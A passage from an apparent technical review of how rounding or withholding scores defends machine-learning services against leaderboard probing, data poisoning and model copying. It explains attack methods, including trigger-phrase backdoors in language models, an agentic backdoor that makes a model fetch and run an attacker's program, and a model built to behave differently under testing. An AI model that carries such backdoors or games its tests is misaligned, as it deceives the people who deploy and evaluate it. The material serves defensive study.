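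Hardt proved that no "faithful" algorithm can have an error that shrinks faster than n^(−1/3). An algorithm is faithful if each new score it releases is likely to be within 1/(2√n) of the actual holdout score. He counts both versions of the Ladder as faithful, although the original rounds too coarsely to meet this definition when η is set to the theoretically recommended size.

In simulations with 100 repetitions, Hardt found that noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n removed most of the harm from the majority vote this attack relies on. Here n is the number of items, so the standard deviation is three percentage points for 10,000 items. The simulations added noise to the scores of random entries and did not run the full Shaky Ladder.

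### Thresholdout and pass/fail tests

A contest server sees only submitted answers, but a company that tests its own models also has the training data. Thresholdout, the reusable-holdout method that Dwork and colleagues published in 2015, takes advantage of this. An analyst asks for the average of some quantity, such as a model's accuracy, and the algorithm computes it on both the training set and the holdout set:

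1. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold T, with some noise added to T, the algorithm returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two are close.
2. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the holdout average with noise added, and deducts one from a budget B.
3. When the budget is used up, the algorithm stops answering.

An analyst who rarely overfits can therefore ask many questions, in theory a number that grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the budget grows more slowly than the square of that size. An attacker who overfits on purpose would quickly exhaust the budget, which protects the holdout set but leaves other users without answers.

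Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the method on data with nothing to learn. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was large enough in each, then built a classifier from the 500 with the strongest training correlations. With an ordinary holdout set, the classifier's measured accuracy was over 63% on both sets. With Thresholdout and T set to 0.04, the classifier did not overfit to the holdout set, and the reported accuracy was at most about four percentage points off.

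In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes were weakly related to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier. Both experiments used less noise and a smaller threshold than the proof requires.

Dwork and colleagues also describe SparseValidate, which answers yes/no questions about the holdout set, such as whether a model has overfitted. It stops after a set number of "yes" answers. If an analyst may ask 1,000 questions and receive at most ten "yes" answers, the sequence of answers carries about 78 bits of information instead of 1,000.

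Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell (2018), in *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation*, applied pass/fail testing to the sale of AI products. They started from the example of Volkswagen, which designed diesel engines to behave differently during emissions tests. A seller who knows the test can do the same with a model, but may not want to give the buyer the model for secret testing. They proposed a cryptographic protocol that computes the score without revealing the model to the buyer or the test to the seller. The system adds noise to the score, compares it with the pass mark, and tells the seller only whether the model passed.

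They prove that n test cases can judge on the order of n² models, ignoring logarithmic factors, even if the seller designs each model in response to earlier results. Models close to the pass mark may get the wrong result. The cryptography is practical for small models. In their experiment, three servers took 15.4 seconds to apply a model of 32 decision trees to one loan applicant's data, though this did not include the noisy pass/fail step.

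### How much data the guarantees require

The theoretical guarantees need more data than most contests have. The table shows how many holdout items would give a 95% chance, with 1,000 submissions, that no score covered by the guarantee is off by more than ten percentage points. The numbers come from the formulas in the proofs.

| Release rule | Holdout items required |
|---|---|
| Exact scores, all models chosen in advance | 530 |
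| Pass/fail without noise | 35,000 |
| Ladder with the best step size, about 0.034 | 43,000 |
| Exact accuracy for adaptively chosen models | 670,000 |
| Thresholdout, at most one overfitted query | 3.5 million |
| Shaky Ladder with the settings in Hardt's proof | 45 million |

The pass/fail guarantee applies to the accuracy that the server compares with the pass mark, but the guarantee for the Ladder and the Shaky Ladder applies only to the best score so far.

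A large number in the table means the proof guarantees only weak protection at this scale, not that the rule leaks more information. The proofs for Thresholdout and the Shaky Ladder have large constants, so their better growth rates help only with very large holdout sets or very many queries. The same is true of noisy pass/fail testing, where the theorem of Buchsbaum and colleagues requires about six million test cases to distinguish models ten points above the pass mark from models ten points below it.

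Zheng estimated that the Ladder needs a million items to keep the error within 0.01, and concluded that this is impossible in most contests. His estimate left out constants and logarithms; with those included, his theorem requires more than 15 million items for 1,000 submissions. But he said he knew of no attack that does as much damage as the theorem allows, so the Ladder may work better in practice than the guarantee suggests.

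### Contestants with several accounts

The Ladder's guarantee depends on each participant having only one account. The server keeps a separate best score for each account, so an attacker who opens a new account gets a score for the first submission from it, however bad that submission is. If the attacker opens a new account for every submission, the Ladder gives no more protection than ordinary score release. In Zheng's simulation of that case, the boosting attack on 1,000 items raised the accuracy from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions.

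With M accounts, Zheng's bound on the error is of the order of (M log k/n)^(1/3), so eight accounts could double the bound. In the example with 10,000 two-class labels, at 1,160 bits per account, an attacker would need at least nine accounts to recover all the labels, even with 100,000 submissions from each.

Showing only exact ranks instead of scores does not solve the problem. Zheng describes an attack that uses two accounts. The attacker submits a random entry from the first account, then submits the same entry from the second with one label changed. The ranks show which entry is better. The account that is behind then submits the better entry with another label changed. If it overtakes the other account, the new label is right, and if its rank stays the same, the old label was right. By repeating this, the attacker can reach a perfect score without seeing any scores. Under the Ladder,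 accounts with nearly equal scores share a rank, so the ranks do not show the effect of changing a single label.

Blum and Hardt suggest that contests that cannot enforce the one-account rule run one copy of the Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each team. The server compares a new entry with each place in turn, so opening a new account does not reset the score to beat.

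The proofs also require the holdout items to be random draws from the same source as the data on which the model will be used. If the two differ, a displayed score can be reliable for the contest but misleading about how the model will perform in later use. The loss must have a fixed maximum, which log-loss lacks unless the server restricts the submitted probabilities. Limiting scores does not help if the contestant gets the holdout labels in some other way.

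### How contests release scores in 2025 and 2026

Recent contests limit the number of submissions and decide the prizes on data that contestants have not been able to probe. On the contest platform Zindi, a participant in a 2026 contest to identify fish ponds in satellite images reported limits of five submissions a day and 100 in total (jonanakai, 2026, *Submission Limits*). The published rules still listed limits of ten and 300, and Zindi replied that it had recently changed them. On another platform, DrivenData, a contestant asked for more than three submissions a week (forum thread started by dongyang-, *Kindly request the possibility of increasing submission opportunities*). The organiser refused, saying it had chosen the limit intentionally.

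A strict cap on submissions can limit leakage about as well as the Ladder. On 10,000 two-class items, 100 exact accuracy scores carry at most about 1,330 bits, close to the 1,160 bits that the Ladder would reveal over 100,000 submissions. But the cap depends on each participant having only one account, and it is much less effective for log-loss, which can reveal several labels at a time.

Some Kaggle contests also withhold the test items. According to Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard*, contestants see only a few examples, and Kaggle substitutes the real test set when they submit. This makes it harder to change the answer to a chosen item and see the effect on the score.

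ARC Prize, a contest in which AI systems solve visual puzzles, combines several of these measures. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 contest attracted 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries, about ten per team, and that the best entry scored 24% on the private test set. In 2026, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, a "semi-private" set determines the standings during the contest, and a separate private set determines the winners at the end. ARC Prize's rules require entrants to publish their code before they receive their official private scores, so a team cannot use that score to improve an entry it has kept secret.

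ARC Prize also compares scores on the semi-private set with scores on a public set, which developers can study freely. It treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign that models have begun to overfit to the semi-private tasks as well. It releases a new version of the test about once a year.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by public vote. A user enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method, turns the votes into ratings. A company can gain from seeing scores that the public doesn't see, even though there are no hidden labels to steal.

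Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies tested many unreleased variants on the site and published only the best result. The researchers identified 27 private variants from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March 2025. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company whose models appear on the leaderboard.

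Testing many variants has much the same effect as opening many accounts. Each rating depends partly on luck, so the best of several is likely to be a lucky one. To demonstrate this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four models in between. Two different variants of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

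The size of the advantage is in dispute. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena, the company that runs the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these figures depend on a spread between variants that the researchers chose arbitrarily. It puts the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says that the gain disappears as new votes come in. It also notes that the ratings of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error.

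By a rough calculation from those margins of error, about 20 points either way, the best of ten equally good variants would score about 16 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 21 points too high. More votes would reduce both figures. Luck alone can therefore move a model past several competitors, but a gain of 50 or 100 points would require real differences between the variants. LMArena argues that finding the best variant is a legitimate use of the site. That is true if the variant is better in general, but less so if it only suits the people who vote there.

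Singh and colleagues recommended that the site publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit each company to perhaps three variants at a time. The site has not adopted either proposal. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, still allows companies to test several variants before a release and receive the results privately. If a company then releases one of these variants, the site marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. The new votes serve as a fresh holdout set, which removes the effect of a lucky early score but not the advantage of having tuned the model to voters' preferences.

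## What score limits do against data poisoning

A server can score a leaderboard contestant's probes at once, because they change only the answers sent in for scoring. Data poisoning changes what the model learns from, so no score can show its effect until the service has retrained the model. Some services retrain on data that anyone can supply. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of PDFRate, an online tool that checks PDF files for malware and then lets users confirm or correct the result. A user who keeps giving false corrections could gradually spoil a model that learns from them.

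### The feedback loop

If such a service also reports its accuracy, an attacker can work in a loop:

1. The attacker contributes a batch of bad data.
2. The service retrains its model and reports the new accuracy.
3. The attacker compares this with the previous figure.
4. The attacker sends more of whatever lowered the accuracy and drops the rest.

A score limit interferes with the third step.

Poisoning is a two-level optimisation problem, in which one optimisation sits inside another. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, write it in essentially this form:

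choose P to maximise W(V, θ*), where θ* = argmin_θ L(T ∪ P, θ)

Here T is the clean training data, P is the set of poisoned records, and V is a set of clean examples for measuring the damage. The inner problem is ordinary training, which finds the model parameters θ* that minimise the training loss L on T and P together. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses P to maximise W, the trained model's error on V.

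The reported accuracy enters the outer problem through W. If V is the service's holdout set and W is the fraction of wrong predictions on V, W is one minus the reported accuracy. The service solves the inner problem for the attacker each time it retrains, so the attacker doesn't need to know the training data or the learning method. Rounding the score makes W look the same for a range of different batches, and removing the score leaves the attacker with no measurement of W.

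Designing poison from reported scores is slow. The strongest attacks calculate a gradient, which gives the most harmful direction in which to change each poisoned record, but this requires the model or an imitation of it. With reported scores, the attacker gets only one number from each retraining. The house-price records that Jagielski and colleagues used have 275 features. An attacker who varied one feature at a time would need 276 retrainings, including one for comparison, to find the best direction for a single record. With one retraining a week, that would take more than five years. Muñoz-González and colleagues also consider trial and error too computationally demanding. Reported scores are more useful for choosing among a few kinds of poison or deciding how much to add.

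### An example with 10,000 holdout items

Suppose a model labels 8,734 of 10,000 holdout items correctly, and each batch of poison makes it mislabel ten more, lowering its accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. The table shows what the service would report under different rules. For threshold release, the previous best is 87% and the margin is one percentage point.

| Batches | Exact score | Whole percentage | Pass/fail at 85% | Threshold release |
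|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.34% | 87% | pass | 87% |
| 1 | 87.24% | 87% | pass | 87% |
| 8 | 86.54% | 87% | pass | 87% |
| 9 | 86.44% | 86% | pass | 87% |
| 19 | 85.44% | 85% | pass | 87% |
| 24 | 84.94% | 85% | fail | 87% |
| 100 | 77.34% | 77% | fail | 87% |

An attacker who can see exact scores sees the effect of the first batch, but if the service rounds scores to whole percentages, the displayed score first changes after nine batches and then after every ten. Comparing five kinds of poison would therefore take five batches with exact scores but up to 50 with rounding. Larger batches would save time, but the attacker would need just as much data and the operator would be more likely to notice them.

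Rounding doesn't hide the effect of a poisoned batch if the accuracy is at a rounding edge. At 86.50%, a single batch would change the displayed score from 87% to 86%. In a contest, an attacker can return to the edge by changing a label back. Poisoned data usually stays in the training set, so an attacker who has crossed the edge would have to raise the accuracy again, for example by contributing good data, before reusing the edge. Other users' data also changes the accuracy in the meantime. Edge searches should therefore work less well for poisoning than for stealing labels.

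Even an exact score may not show the effect of a small batch, because randomness in training can make two models trained on the same data differ in accuracy. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) ran some of the attacks in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* three times each, and the loss of accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.12 points. If retraining alone produces a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the attacker would have to average the scores from about eight retrainings with the batch and eight without it before an effect of 0.1 points was twice its standard error, and a service that retrains once per batch does not offer that many.

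### Hiding damage from customers

Threshold release gives no information to an attacker who only lowers the accuracy, but it also hides the drop from customers, who would still see 87% after 100 batches, when the true figure was 77%. Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm guarantees an accurate score for the best entry so far, which is enough for a contest, but customers of a prediction service need to know how good the current model is.

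The displayed score would remain correct if the service applied the same rule to its models, keeping the old one in use until a new one beat it by the margin. Marshall and colleagues recommend that security reviewers ask whether a service can restore an earlier version of its model after contamination. But a malware detector that stays in use for months because no new version has beaten it on an old test set may miss new kinds of malware.

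The service could instead release a new score whenever the accuracy has moved by a full point in either direction since the last release. In the example, customers and the attacker would both learn of the damage after ten batches. The attacker could not use the same edge repeatedly, because the accuracy would have to move another full point before each further release.

Rounding to whole percentages harms customers much less, because the displayed figure is never more than half a point off. With a pass mark of 85%, the service in the example could lose more than two points before customers saw any change, but they would at least learn when it fell below the promised standard.

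### Attacks that learn from feedback

Attackers have used feedback mainly against recommender systems, which suggest products or videos based on what other users chose. They poison the data with fake users whose activity promotes a particular item. *PoisonRec* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses reinforcement learning to train a program that injects fake activity, receives a reward that depends on the result, and adjusts its strategy. According to the review *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024), the program needs no knowledge of the recommender's internal structure. The review also describes CopyAttack (2021), in which the attacker uses "spy user" accounts to check whether the fake data has had the desired effect.

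Spy users get their feedback from the recommendations, so rounding or hiding the system's accuracy would not affect them. The operator can't withhold recommendations without closing the service, but it could make the feedback less useful by updating the model less often or delaying the effect of new accounts. *Towards Robust Recommendation* notes that reinforcement learning needs a lot of data and can be unstable, which suggests that slower feedback would be a real obstacle.

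Attackers can respond by building a simulator. *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (2020) takes this approach because real systems are huge, take a long time to train and restrict access. The attacker trains a program on a simulated recommender and uses an approximation to estimate how each fake record would change the recommendations. In the experiments, this method promoted the chosen items better than every method the researchers compared it with.

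*FRAME* (2025), a framework for assessing risks to machine learning systems, separates poisoning attacks that use returned scores from those that use only the system's decisions. It also distinguishes feedback during training from feedback once the model is in use. A brief search found no experiment that tests a limit on returned accuracy against any of these attacks, and no attack newer than CopyAttack that learns from a live recommender in this way. The protection in the example above is therefore calculated, and nobody appears to have measured it. A direct test would give the same attacker exact scores, rounded scores or no scores, and compare the damage from equal amounts of poisoned data.

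Marshall and colleagues' guidance does not recommend score limits against poisoning either. It recommends monitoring and cleaning the training data and using learning methods that tolerate bad records. It does recommend returning as little information as possible, but as a defence against attackers who try to reconstruct private training data from a model's answers.

### Attacks tuned on a surrogate model

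An attacker who has similar data can solve both levels of the optimisation problem privately. Muñoz-González and colleagues describe how the attacker splits this substitute data in two, trains a surrogate model on one part plus the poison, and measures the damage on the other. This validation score replaces the one the service might have returned, and it is exact, free and always available.

Jagielski and colleagues tested this approach on linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. Their main attack copies some records at random and replaces the value to be predicted in each copy with an extreme one. It then repeatedly adjusts each copy in the direction that most increases the model's error, retraining the surrogate as it goes, and stops when the error no longer rises. The attack took five to seven minutes on the house-price data.

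In one of their datasets, the model predicted doses of the blood thinner warfarin. When poison made up 20% of the training data, the predicted dose changed by at least 139% for half of the patients. With 8% poison, it changed by at least 75% for half of them. The attacker in these tests knew the real training data. To find out how much that mattered, the researchers also prepared poison using substitute data and tested it against models trained on the real data. In nine of twelve comparisons, the resulting error was within 12% of the error from the same attack prepared with the real data. In the two large exceptions, both on house prices, it was 0.48 and 1.78 times as large.

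These attackers still knew which features and which learning algorithm the model used. In a simpler attack from the same study, the attacker does not need to know the algorithm. The attacker generates records with roughly the same averages and correlations as the training data, queries the model for its prediction on each, and gives each record whichever extreme value, 0 or 1, is further from that prediction. This attack took about a tenth of a second to prepare and was usually somewhat less damaging than the main attack. Rounding the predictions would hardly hinder it, because the attacker only needs to know whether each one is above or below one half.

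Neural networks are harder to damage in this way. Lu and colleagues added poison equal to 3% of the training set and measured accuracy on 10,000 test images. They compared mislabelling images with using an optimised attack, in which the attacker knew the training data, model type and training procedure but had no access to the test set. The table shows the exact accuracy, with the nearest whole percentage in brackets.

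| Model and images | No poison | Wrong labels | Optimised attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network, handwritten digits | 98.04% (98%) | 97.99% (98%) | 96.54% (97%) |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 99.13% (99%) | 99.12% (99%) | 98.02% (98%) |
| Convolutional network, small photographs | 69.44% (69%) | 68.99% (69%) | 65.15% (65%) |
| ResNet-18, small photographs | 94.95% (95%) | 94.79% (95%) | 89.41% (89%) |

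Rounding accuracy scores to whole percentages would have hidden the effect of every attack that used wrong labels, but of none of the optimised attacks. It therefore hides only the weak attacks, where feedback could help the attacker. The optimised attacks were stronger and needed 15 to 162 hours of private computation, but no feedback from the victim.

A surrogate is still an imperfect substitute for feedback from the real model. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) compared several attacks on image classifiers and found that most did much worse when the victim's network was of a different type from the surrogate used to prepare the poison. An attacker in that position would gain from learning how the real model had responded. But these attacks aim to change the model's answers for particular images, so the useful feedback is its answers for those images, which barely affect its overall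 accuracy.

### Backdoors and other targeted attacks

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase or pattern of pixels. A test set without the trigger therefore gives almost the same score whether or not the attack has worked, so neither an exact nor a rounded score helps the attacker. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, explain that deep neural networks have enough capacity to memorise poisoned examples without getting much worse at ordinary ones.

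Attacks on a single chosen input have a similarly small effect on accuracy. *MetaPoison* (2020), which introduced one such attack, trained 72 image classifiers at each of three levels of poisoning. Accuracy on ordinary validation images rose at the same rate in all three groups and ended at about 80%. However, the models' response to the attacker's target clearly depended on the amount of poison.

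Lederer, Maimon and Rokach (2023), in *Silent Killer*, used a surrogate model to prepare a backdoor for image classifiers. They found a faint pattern that made the surrogate mistake one class for another, and used it as the trigger. They then altered 500 training images, 1% of the total, without changing any labels, so that a model learning to classify them would also learn to respond to the trigger. They found no noticeable loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

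When the victim's network was of a different type from the surrogate, the trigger worked in 32% to 96% of cases. The result depended heavily on the surrogate. Against ResNet18, poison prepared on a network called MobileNetV2 worked 32% of the time, while poison prepared on VGG11 worked 77% of the time. An attacker would therefore benefit from knowing which surrogate matched the victim best, but could find out by submitting a few images with the trigger and reading the predicted labels, which a label-only interface would still return. However, the researchers assumed that the attacker had the victim's training set, which is realistic only for public data.

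Language models are exposed to backdoors because developers train them on text from the public web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) investigated how many poisoned documents an attacker would need to create a backdoor. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the study. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

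Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when their training text included 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training text, but this did not protect them. In a separate experiment, the researchers poisoned the later stage of training in which a model learns to refuse harmful requests. The backdoored models scored about as well on standard tests as unpoisoned models.

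These backdoors were simple. Anthropic said it was unclear whether the finding would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The study also did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (October 2026) followed a more harmful backdoor through all these stages. They trained models to carry out tasks by issuing computer commands. A file path containing a particular company name triggered the backdoor, which made the model download and run a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could add documents to the first stage of training but knew nothing about the rest of the process and received no feedback.

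When poison made up 0.1% of the training text, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test prompts. The smallest, with 0.6 billion, did so for 13.1%. After the first stage, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Neither an attacker nor a customer could have told from these scores that there was a backdoor.

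The poison came to about 100 million tokens, or pieces of text, compared with about 420,000 tokens across 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' study. The success rate fell sharply with less poison, though it was still above zero for the largest model at about 500,000 tokens. A few hundred documents may therefore be enough for a simple backdoor but not for a reliable one of this kind.

Hu and colleagues also found that documents stating the rule in ordinary prose usually worked better than examples of the model obeying it. An attacker with enough computing power could learn this by training private models. After the attack, the attacker also gets feedback from their own server, which receives a request whenever a model downloads the malicious program.

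### Rejecting data that lowers accuracy

A service that uses Reject on Negative Impact (RONI) trains its model with and without a new record, compares the two versions on a validation set, and discards the record if it makes the model perform too much worse.

Jagielski and colleagues say that RONI had some success with spam filters, where an attacker could do visible harm with one email containing every word in the dictionary. It is much weaker when each record does little harm. If 100 records together cause a classifier to get ten more items wrong, each record accounts for a tenth of an item on average, so testing them one at a time will usually show no change. With a validation set of 50 items, as in Jagielski and colleagues' tests, accuracy can change only in steps of two percentage points.

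In their regression experiments, one group of models had 18% more error with RONI than with no defence. They proposed a different method, TRIM, which repeatedly fits the model to the records that agree best with it and ignores the others. TRIM kept the error within 1% of that of an unpoisoned model. RONI retrains the model many times, so it took about 15 seconds on data that TRIM processed in 0.02 seconds. RONI cannot be expected to stop a backdoor that leaves the validation score unchanged, and it may reject good records if the validation set contains poisoned ones.

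RONI can also give the attacker feedback. If contributors can see whether the service accepted their data, they can learn from each decision whether that data lowered the accuracy by more than the permitted amount. Jagielski and colleagues do not discuss this, but it follows from how the method works. Suppose the service tests whole batches and rejects any that makes more than five additional items wrong. An attacker whose batch is rejected for making ten more items wrong can try one half as strong. That batch makes five wrong, so it passes, and twenty like it would lower the accuracy by a full point. If the attacker can choose from 1,000 strengths of poison, and stronger poison always does more harm, ten decisions are enough to find the strongest one the service will accept.

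These decisions are more useful to an attacker than a rounded score. The service compares each new batch with the current model, so the attacker is always within five items of a change in the answer, however far the accuracy has fallen. A rejected batch also leaves the model unchanged, so the attacker can try again without repairing anything.

The operator can prevent the gradual decline by comparing each new model with one trained only on trusted data, so that small losses add up until the service rejects a batch. It can also keep its decisions secret or announce them only for large groups of contributors at a time. With secret decisions, however, honest contributors would not find out that the service had discarded their data and so could not correct a mistake in it. An attacker who can query the model may also still be able to infer the decision. After submitting a file with a false label,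 the attacker can send the same file for classification once the model has been updated. If the model now gives the false label, the service probably accepted the data.

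## Rounding or removing confidence scores to prevent model copying

A model calculates a confidence score from an input that the caller chose. If the calculation is simple, the caller can work backwards from a few scores to the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and then use the model without paying for it. An operator can make copying harder by rounding, removing or altering the scores.

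### Solving for the parameters

Logistic regression is a simple, widely used model that chooses between two classes. It multiplies each of an input's d features by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. With two features, the total is z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, and the confidence score is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A caller who knows p can calculate z = ln(p/(1 − p)), so each exact score gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and constant. There are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough to solve for them, as long as no equation follows from the others.

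Suppose the model has w₁ = 2, w₂ = −1 and b = −0.5. An attacker who doesn't know these values sends three inputs.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Score returned | z | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.377541 | −0.5 | b = −0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.817574 | 1.5 | w₁ + b = 1.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.182426 | −1.5 | w₂ + b = −1.5 |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1, so the attacker now has an exact copy of the model. The number of queries needed depends only on the number of features, so training the model on more records doesn't make it harder to copy.

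Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) introduced this attack on commercial services in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. They trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, a smaller provider, then copied them using only the public query interface. One Amazon model sorted images of handwritten digits into ten classes. It had 65 parameters for each class, and copying it took 650 queries and 70 seconds and cost seven cents. Copying another, which predicted people's income, took more queries (1,485) because Amazon first sorted numerical features into ranges, and the attackers had to find the boundaries of each range. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input the researchers tested.

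An attacker can't solve directly for a neural network's parameters, but can adjust a copy until its scores match those the service returns. Tramèr and colleagues used 11,125 queries to copy a small network with 2,225 parameters, and the copy agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of inputs.

### Rounding the scores

Rounding introduces an error into each equation, but the error is often small. If the service in the example rounds to two decimals, it returns 0.38, 0.82 and 0.18, and the attacker's solution is w₁ = 2.006, w₂ = −1.027 and b = −0.490. With one decimal, the solution is 1.79, −0.98 and −0.41. When x₂ is 0, the original model changes its prediction at x₁ = 0.25, the copy made from two decimals at 0.244, and the copy made from one decimal at 0.226. An attacker can reduce these errors further by sending more inputs and finding the parameters that best fit all the answers.

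Rounding hides more when the model is confident. A displayed score of 0.50 means that z is between −0.02 and 0.02, but a displayed 0.99 means that z is between 4.18 and 5.29. An attacker who can choose inputs can avoid this problem by looking for ones that score close to 0.50.

When Tramèr and colleagues did their experiments, Amazon returned confidence scores with 16 significant digits and BigML returned them with five decimals. The researchers tested rounding on models that extend logistic regression to several classes. Rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on the attack. Rounding to three or two decimals made the copies less accurate, but they were still far better than copies made from labels alone.

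In these tests, the attacker treated the rounded scores as exact. An attacker who allows for the rounding can search for a point where the displayed score changes. For example, where it changes from 0.50 to 0.51, the true score is 0.505, which gives z exactly. Finding such a point to nine decimal places takes about 30 queries, because each query halves the remaining interval. An exact copy would then take about 30(d + 1) queries instead of d + 1, or about 3,000 for a model with 100 features.

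### Decision trees

Rounding works better for some decision trees. A decision tree puts each input through a series of tests, such as whether income is above 40,000, and gives the same label and score to every input that reaches the same end point, or leaf. Because the score doesn't vary smoothly with the input, an attacker has no equations to solve.

Tramèr and colleagues used the confidence score to identify which leaf of a decision tree an input had reached. They changed one feature at a time, and a new score meant that the input had reached a different leaf. They then found the threshold where the tree split by repeatedly halving the interval between the two inputs. Copying a 26-leaf BigML tree for assessing credit risk took 1,150 queries.

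Rounding can make two leaves return the same score, so the attacker misses the threshold between them. For most of the classification trees in the study, rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack. Two trees, one for tax data and one for sorting email, were just as easy to copy until the scores were rounded to two decimals. Rounding the scores did not protect trees that predict a number, because the predicted number identified the leaf.

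BigML also answered queries with missing features, returning the score at the point where the tree stopped for lack of a feature. This let the attacker work down the tree from its first test, and cut the queries needed for the tax tree from 101,057 to 29,609. A service can refuse incomplete queries without making its scores less precise, though some customers may not have every feature.

### Copying from labels alone

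If a service removes the scores, an attacker can still look for the boundary between two classes. Starting from two inputs with different labels, the same halving search finds a point where z is almost exactly 0, and enough such points determine the boundary. They don't determine the confidence scores, because doubling both the weights and the constant would change the scores without moving the boundary.

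Each label from a two-class model carries at most one bit, whereas an exact score carries dozens. Tramèr and colleagues' measurements reflect this difference:

| Model | Queries with exact scores | Queries with labels only | Agreement of the label-only copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class logistic regression, boundary search | 41 | 2,050 | close to exact |
| Two-class logistic regression, retraining | 41 | 827 | over 99% |
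| Several-class logistic regression, retraining | 260 | 26,000 | over 99.9% |
| Small neural network, retraining | 5,410 | 108,200 | about 98–99% |

The figures are averages over several datasets. In retraining, the attacker trains a copy on the labels received so far, then queries the inputs the copy is least certain about. This didn't help with neural networks, so the last row uses random inputs instead. With exact scores, the neural network copies agreed with the originals on more than 99.9% of inputs.

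Removing the scores therefore made these attacks take 20 to 100 times as long, but they were still cheap. Copying the digit model from labels would take 65,000 queries. That would cost $6.50 at Amazon's price at the time, $0.0001 per prediction, and would take less than two hours at a tenth of a second per query.

### Measuring the rounding steps of a neural network

Rounding looks more promising against attacks that try to recover a neural network's exact parameters, because these attacks rely on tiny differences between scores. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output a weighted sum of their inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network's output along any straight line through the input space is a series of straight segments, with a bend wherever a neuron switches on or off. The change in slope at a bend reveals that neuron's weights, up to a scaling factor.

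In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used this property to recover a network with 100,000 parameters in about three million queries. They measured slopes between points very close together, so they had to detect output differences as small as 10⁻¹¹, which rounding removes.

Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja tested this defence in *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, a 2026 student course report from MIT. They rounded the network's raw output to N bits, or the nearest multiple of 2^(1−N). The 2020 attack succeeded in eight of nine trials at 64 bits but failed in all nine at 32 bits, although rounding to 32 bits changed the output by only about one part in ten billion.

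They then designed an attack that measures slopes over much longer distances. Suppose the service rounds to the nearest 0.01, and the displayed output rises from 0.31 to 0.97 between two points that are 2 units apart on a straight segment. The measured slope is 0.33, with a rounding error of at most 0.005. Between two points 0.001 apart, the output would rise by only 0.00033, so the displayed value would usually stay the same. The attack widens the distance until the output has crossed at least 64 rounding steps where possible, and checks the midpoint to make sure there is no bend between the two points.

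The table shows how often this attack succeeded on networks with one hidden layer, the layer of neurons between input and output.

| Bits | Rounding step | 20 inputs, 10 neurons | 40 inputs, 20 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.0000000005 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 24 | 0.0000001 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 20 | 0.000002 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 18 | 0.000008 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 16 | 0.00003 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
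| 14 or fewer | 0.0001 or more | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Noman and colleagues used a lenient standard, counting a copy as successful if its average error was less than half the average size of the output. The error was around 0.01% at 32 bits and under 10% at 20 bits, so copies close to the limit were much worse than those made from finely rounded outputs.

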